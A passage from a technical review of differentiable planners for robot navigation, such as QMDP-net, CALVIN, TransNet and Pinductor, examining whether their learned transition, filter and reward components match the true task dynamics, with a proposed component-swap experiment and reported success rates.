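
The model chose the better plan in all three comparisons, including two plans of more than 30 steps. This is weak evidence, since guessing would do as well one time in eight. In the zombie task, the model also predicted only about a third of the sword's real advantage.

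Khan and colleagues separately tested whether the same model could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. It ranked the true state first only 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for a random model. The plan test was easier because the plans had such different results.

The test was also easier than real planning, in which a planner searches many plans and picks the one its model rates highest. The model may overrate that plan, as happened with the false shortcut that made the planner fail in the Block task of Six and colleagues. A stricter test would have the planner choose a plan using the learned model, then run both that plan and the alternatives in the real environment.

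On a physical robot, there may be no true reward to compare with, so Han and colleagues checked their model against their own learned reward function, using held-out recordings of block pushing. The model could predict the learned reward and responded to changes in the action, though only modestly, and its predictions got worse further into the future. They treat this as a limit on how far ahead the robot's plans can be trusted. Passing this test shows that the dynamics model and the reward function fit together, but the learned reward could still be wrong.

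Han and colleagues also compared the robot's planner with its policy network acting alone. Early in training, the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often in every run. Once the learned reward had settled, the policy did better. They attribute the change to the planner averaging its sampled plans, which moves it away from the best one. Poor planning results at that stage would therefore not have meant that the model was bad.

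### A protocol for QMDP-net

Karkus and colleagues published no experiments that swap parts of QMDP-net, but the stochastic 18×18 grid could be used for this test. An experimenter would train several networks from different random initializations, then run the following versions of each on the same 500 maps, with the same starting positions, goals and sequences of random numbers.

| Version | Belief | Planner's transitions | Reward |
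|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| 2 | Exact | Learned | Learned |
| 3 | Learned | True | Learned |
| 4 | Learned | Learned | True |
| 5 | Learned | True | True |
| 6 | Exact | True | True |

Before any swap, the experimenter has to match the planner's internal actions to the real ones and put the true kernels and rewards in the network's order. If the output layer blends several internal actions into one real action, there is no correct place for a true kernel or reward. It then makes sense only to swap the whole planner and bypass the output layer.

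After each change to the transitions or rewards, the planner should run all its rounds again from zero, since the old Q values were computed with the old transitions or rewards. The robot should then take the action with the highest score. Sampling from the softmax would distort the comparison, because a reward on a larger scale puts more probability on the top action without changing the plan.

Comparing version 2 with version 1 shows whether errors in the filter affect the robot's success. If they do, the experimenter can restore the filter kernels and the observation step separately. To restore the observation step, the experimenter can replace the number the filter computes for each cell with the true probability of the sensor reading in that cell.

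Measuring the effect of the transitions requires comparing version 3 with version 1 and version 5 with version 4. If the true transitions improve results with the true reward but worsen them with the learned reward, the learned reward has adapted to the learned kernels. The experimenter should test both the open-space kernel in every cell and the full model with walls as the true transitions. If only the full model changes the results, the restriction to one shared kernel matters more than the kernel's values.

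Version 4 combines the true reward with kernels that let the robot enter walls. The task defines no reward for acting inside an obstacle, so the experimenter has to choose one, and that choice could determine the result. If each such action received only the ordinary step penalty of 0.1, a plan could cross a wall with a single bump penalty of 10, equal to 100 ordinary steps. Few detours on an 18×18 grid are that long, but on larger maps the planner might choose a path through the wall, and the real robot would keep bumping into it.

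Version 6 is ordinary QMDP. Success rates may not separate the versions on this grid, because QMDP-net's published rate is 98.8 per cent. It fails on only six maps out of 500, so even a perfect replacement part could correct at most six failures. Average reward would be a more sensitive measure. A harder task would also help, such as the stochastic maze, where QMDP-net fails on about 30 maps in 500.

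The experimenter should then repeat versions 1 and 6 with different numbers of rounds, such as 27, 54, 108 and 270. If version 1 gets worse beyond 54 rounds and version 6 does not, the learned model depends on its training depth.

One known error could go undetected in all of these swaps. In this error, the learned kernel has no failed moves, and rewards that are 1.25 times too large offset this. In open space and without discounting, replacing either part with the true one only changes the scale of the values, which doesn't change the plan. The robot would act identically in versions 1, 3, 4 and 5, although the kernel is wrong. Either the action-change test or a look at the kernel would reveal the error.

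## Can a planner be built so that its parts match the task?

A network that uses the same transition kernel in every cell can represent a wall only as a place with a low reward. Ishida and Henriques (2021) measured how well this works in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*. They trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes. In 24.6 per cent of states, the network scored at least one move into a wall as high as a valid move, or higher.

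This is an upper limit on the chance of a collision, though Ishida and Henriques describe it as the chance itself and call it unacceptably high. A state counts as a failure even if the colliding move outscores only the worst valid move, but the robot takes only the highest-scoring move. The robot also often got stuck at false peaks in the network's value map.

Using low rewards to represent walls is a problem because the right penalty for a wall depends on what is behind it. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.95, and a wall one cell thick separates the robot from the goal. With a penalty of 4 on the wall cell, the planner values the route through the wall at 0.95 × 10 − 4 = 5.5. If the route around the wall takes 10 moves, it is worth 6.3 and the planner chooses it. If it takes 40 moves, as it easily might in a maze, it is worth 1.35 and the planner sends the robot into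 the wall. A larger penalty would solve this, and the network could represent one. But the demonstrations are shortest paths that never touch a wall, so training probably does little to increase the penalty once the expert's moves score highest.

### A separate predictor for walls

Ishida and Henriques's own planner, CALVIN, divides the transition model in two. A motion model M(a, d) gives the probability that action a moves the robot by displacement d, and is the same in every cell. A second network looks at the map and predicts A(s, a), the probability that action a is possible in state s. An impossible action leads to an added failure state, F, which ends the episode:

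T(s, a, F) = 1 − A(s, a)

T(s, a, s + d) = A(s, a) M(a, d)

The expected reward combines a learned reward for failure, r_F, with a learned reward r(a, d) for each possible move:

R(s, a) = (1 − A(s, a)) r_F + A(s, a) Σ_d M(a, d) r(a, d)

Value iteration then uses:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ A(s, a) Σ_d M(a, d) V(s + d)

(To finish, the robot has to take a "done" action at the target. This ends the episode, so its Q value has no last term.)

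In the example, suppose A is 0.02 for the move into the wall and r_F is −1. The move is then worth 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 9.5 = −0.79. The value behind the wall contributes little to this total, however long the way round is.

With CALVIN, the share of states in which a colliding move matched or beat a valid one fell from 24.6 to 1.6 per cent. In fully visible mazes, CALVIN reached the target in 99.0 per cent of trials, compared with 75.6 per cent for the value iteration network, whose results varied widely between training runs.

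The new structure did not work well without extra training targets. One added loss compares the motion model with the robot's actual displacement at each step of a demonstration. Another trains the availability network to favour the expert's action. Ishida and Henriques removed each in turn, in mazes that the robot had to explore as it went:

| Losses used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Expert's action, motion and availability | 92.2% |
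| Expert's action and motion | 84.1% |
| Expert's action and availability | 8.3% |

The network could represent the right motion model, but without the motion loss it nearly always failed. When Ishida and Henriques added the robot's heading to the state, they found that planners without this loss did not learn correct motion kernels.

### Which parts of CALVIN can a reader trust?

The motion model is the easiest part to interpret literally, because its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies of the observed displacements. The expert avoids walls, so these are the frequencies for open space. Ishida and Henriques show the learned kernels for "move forward" at eight headings in a simulator with noisy motion. The kernels spread probability over several next positions. Ishida and Henriques added the noise themselves but did not compare the kernels with it numerically.

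The availability network is harder to interpret. Its extra loss raises the score of the expert's action relative to all others, and the expert avoids both impossible moves and pointless ones. A low value of A may therefore indicate a wall or a move the expert would not choose. The ambiguity is clearest for the "done" action, whose availability becomes high at the target once the robot has seen it.

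The failure state does not exist in any task where a robot that bumps into a wall stays where it is and continues, as on QMDP-net's grid. Including it in the planner is an error, but a harmless one as long as bumping into a wall is never the best action.

CALVIN's rewards do not match the task's either. The task rewards only reaching the target, but in mazes that the robot has to explore, the network gives high rewards to unexplored areas. Once the target comes into view, the high rewards form a single peak around it instead. Value iteration assumes a known map and includes no reward for exploring, so the learned rewards supply the incentive. Ishida and Henriques describe CALVIN's rewards and values as fully interpretable, which is true of their role in the calculation. But someone who read the reward map as a description of the task would conclude that the robot's job was to visit unexplored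 places.

CALVIN also assumes that the robot knows its position, so CALVIN has no filter to check. Its motion loss requires recorded positions, which QMDP-net's training data do not include.

### Kernels that depend on nearby walls

Collins and Kurniawati kept QMDP-net's filter and planner and changed only the transition model. Their first network, TransNet, sorts cells into 16 classes according to which of the four neighbouring cells contain obstacles, and learns a separate kernel for each action in each class. For example, all cells with a wall only to the south share one kernel for "move south".

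Collins and Kurniawati printed two of the planner's learned kernels for this action and judged them "as expected", but did not compare them with the true probabilities. The table compares the kernels with those probabilities, assuming that a failed or blocked move leaves the robot in place and that moves fail with probability 0.2, as on QMDP-net's original grid.

| Displacement | Open cell, true | Open cell, learned | Wall to the south, true | Wall to the south, learned |
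|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.8 | 0.772 | 0 | 0.008 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.190 |
| West | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.261 |
| East | 0 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.339 |
| North | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Diagonal (all four) | 0 | 0.166 | 0 | 0.160 |

TransNet learned that the robot can't move south through a wall, whereas QMDP-net's shared kernel gave that move a probability of 0.987 everywhere. But TransNet's planner gives a robot that pushes against the wall a 60 per cent chance of sliding sideways, when it should stay where it is. A robot can go east by choosing "east" instead of pushing against the wall, so this error probably changes few plans, and demonstrations that mostly avoid walls would rarely correct it.

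In open cells, the learned kernel moves the robot south by 0.79 cells on average, almost exactly the true 0.8. It produces this average through diagonal and backward steps instead of failed moves, to which it still assigns almost no probability. Making the network able to represent the right transition model therefore corrected the error that mattered most for planning but left other errors in place.

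The policies improved much more clearly. Collins and Kurniawati compared TransNet with QMDP-net and with the expert, which had produced the demonstrations by running QMDP on the true model. In the last two tasks, one of two gates is open at any time, and which one is open changes at random.

| Stochastic task | QMDP, true model | QMDP-net | TransNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grid | 98.0% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
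| 9×9 maze | 88.4% | 73.6% | 97.8% |
| 9×9 maze with gates, trained without gates | 85.2% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| 9×9 maze with gates, trained with gates | 89.8% | 66.8% | 87.6% |

TransNet may have beaten QMDP-net because its walls were more accurate. It also beat the expert in three of these tasks, which more accurate walls can't explain, because the expert already had a perfect model and the same planner. TransNet's advantage over the expert must come from compensating errors, from training only on the expert's successful runs, or from both.

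The amount of training data also matters. With 2,000 demonstrations on the 10×10 grid, QMDP-net succeeded in 70.4 per cent of trials and TransNet in 98.2 per cent. With 50,000, the figures were 97.2 and 99.2 per cent. This suggests that QMDP-net can learn rewards that make up for its missing walls, at least on small maps, but needs many more examples to do so.

LCI-Net, Collins and Kurniawati's later design, has no fixed classes. A small convolutional network looks at the map around each cell and computes that cell's transition probabilities directly. The designer also chooses which displacements the model can represent. Collins and Kurniawati trained it on 9×9 mazes with gates and tested it on 29×29 ones:

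| Transition model | Trained without gates | Trained with gates |
|---|---|---|
| QMDP-net's shared kernels | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| LCI-Net, all nine displacements | 30.2% | 59.0% |
| LCI-Net, no diagonals | 74.3% | 60.4% |

The last version rules out diagonal moves, which the robot in this task can't make anyway. This change more than doubled the success rate in one column and made almost no difference in the other. On mazes of the size used in training, the gains over QMDP-net were smaller, ranging from 5.5 to 17 percentage points. The baseline is also uncertain. For 9×9 mazes with gates, after training without gates, Collins and Kurniawati report a QMDP-net success rate of 71.0 per cent in the TransNet paper and 88.7 per cent in the LCI-Net paper.

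The true dynamics of every test task in the LCI-Net paper were known, because they had been specified in advance. For LCI-Net, however, the paper reports only how well the robot did and does not compare any learned transitions with the true ones.

### Training the parts first

A designer can also train each part on its own target and then train all the parts together. Jonschkowski and colleagues tried this with their particle filter in three simulated mazes. With separate training alone, results stopped improving after about 125 recorded trajectories. Joint training alone did better, and separate training followed by joint training did best. They suggest that each model learns its function during separate training and then learns during joint training how its errors affect the final estimate.

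But the motion model lost the accuracy gained in the first stage during the second, and ended up overestimating the noise, as it did when joint training was the only stage. Training the parts first gives them a good starting point, but nothing keeps them there once the objective changes. CALVIN's motion loss stays active throughout training, so it keeps pulling the motion model towards the observed moves. A designer who needs an exact match could go further and freeze the fitted part while the others continue to learn.

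Some parts don't need to be learned. Jonschkowski and colleagues normally gave their filter the equations that convert a measured movement into a new position, and the filter learned only the noise. In one maze, the error rate was 1.6 per cent with the known equations, 2.7 per cent when the filter had to learn them, and 6.0 per cent with a general-purpose recurrent network.

### Learning the model first and planning afterwards

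If training never passes through the planner, it doesn't push the model to adapt to the planner's weaknesses. Pinductor, a system by Six and colleagues, works this way. A language model receives a description of the task, ten recorded trajectories without hidden states, and a list of the variables that make up a state, such as the agent's position and direction. It writes programs for the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards.

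A particle filter runs each set of programs on the recorded actions and scores how well the predicted observations match the real ones. The language model then receives the worst mismatches, along with situations where its earlier attempts predict different next states, and revises the programs. In the Lava task, models produced by a single request, without revision, won 8 per cent of episodes, compared with 83 per cent for the full procedure.

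The state variables have names, so anyone can check the programs against the simulator rule by rule. This makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. In the Block task, the demonstrations did not show what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row, so the language model's rule for that case was a guess. Six and colleagues sent it the same request fifty times, and only 36 per cent of the replies contained an exactly correct model. Pinductor won 60 per cent of Block episodes, while a similar system that is given the hidden states after each episode won all of them. More varied demonstrations would help here, though models with different hidden dynamics can sometimes predict the same observations correctly.

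Tan and Xu prove a limit on their algorithm's regret rather than producing readable programs. Regret is the reward the algorithm loses compared with the best possible policy. The algorithm chooses the transition and observation models that make the recorded history most likely, tracks the state with a particle filter, and plans d steps ahead with beliefs before using the QMDP shortcut. The limit is a sum of terms for the learned model, the particle filter, the random sampling in the planner and the QMDP shortcut, so a designer can see which term to reduce.

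The term for the shortcut depends on how much the robot would gain from knowing its state before it acts:

Ξ = max over beliefs b of [Σₛ b(s) V(s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)]

Suppose again that the robot is next to the goal but doesn't know on which side, and that moving towards the goal is worth 10 and moving away is worth 4. If it knew its position, it could always get 10. If both sides are equally likely, either move is worth 7 on average, so the gap is 3. Tan and Xu prove that the shortcut changes the planned value by at most γᵈ⁺¹ Ξ / (1 − γ).

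They checked the terms on a version of the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens for noisy clues about which of two doors hides a tiger. The error from the shortcut fell from 0.314 with no belief planning to 0.022 with 12 steps. That is a factor of 0.8 per step, the same as the discount factor, as the theory predicts.

The guarantee does not apply to QMDP-net's grid, because a robot that moves one cell at a time breaks the mixing condition. The bound on the particle filter's error would be of little use there anyway, because it depends on how widely the probabilities of a reading vary. With four sensors that each err 10 per cent of the time, these probabilities range from 0.0001 to 0.656. If the discount factor were 0.9, even ten times as many particles would not noticeably lower the bound. Tan and Xu's experiments with neural networks also use d = 0, the QMDP case. They present these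 experiments as demonstrating that the method is practical and do not claim that the theory covers them.

### Accuracy against performance

An accurate model is easier to reuse. If the goal changes, a designer can keep the transition model and replace the reward function. If the robot's wheels wear down and more of its moves fail, the designer can update the transition model alone. In a network whose rewards compensate for errors in its transition model, either change may require retraining the whole network.

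With a weak planner, though, insisting on accurate parts can lower the success rate. In the 9×9 maze, QMDP with a perfect model succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials, while TransNet reached 97.8 per cent with the same planner and partly wrong kernels. A designer who kept QMDP and required correct parts would have to accept roughly the lower rate.

A better planner would remove the conflict, but it can require a lot of computation. Tan and Xu note that a belief tree branches on every combination of action and reading. With the grid's five actions and 16 possible readings, each step multiplies the tree's size by up to 80, giving up to 512,000 branches after three steps and about 260 billion after six. Sampling avoids exploring them all but introduces some error. A planner that works with beliefs can also fail even when it has the true model. On the two harder versions of Minesweeper that Six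 and colleagues tried, their planner did badly with both the true model and a learned one.

If a robot will always do one task with one planner that uses little compute, it is sensible to train for good behaviour, but the designer should not expect the planner's parts to match the task. If the goals will change, it makes more sense to learn the model separately and use more compute for planning.

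CALVIN suggests a compromise, since its motion model has to match the observed moves but its rewards can compensate for what the planner leaves out, such as the value of exploring. A designer could apply the same division to QMDP-net by fitting the filter and planner kernels to recorded positions, freezing them, and training only the rewards through the planner. The rewards would still differ from the task's, but anyone inspecting the network would know to look for the compensation in the rewards.
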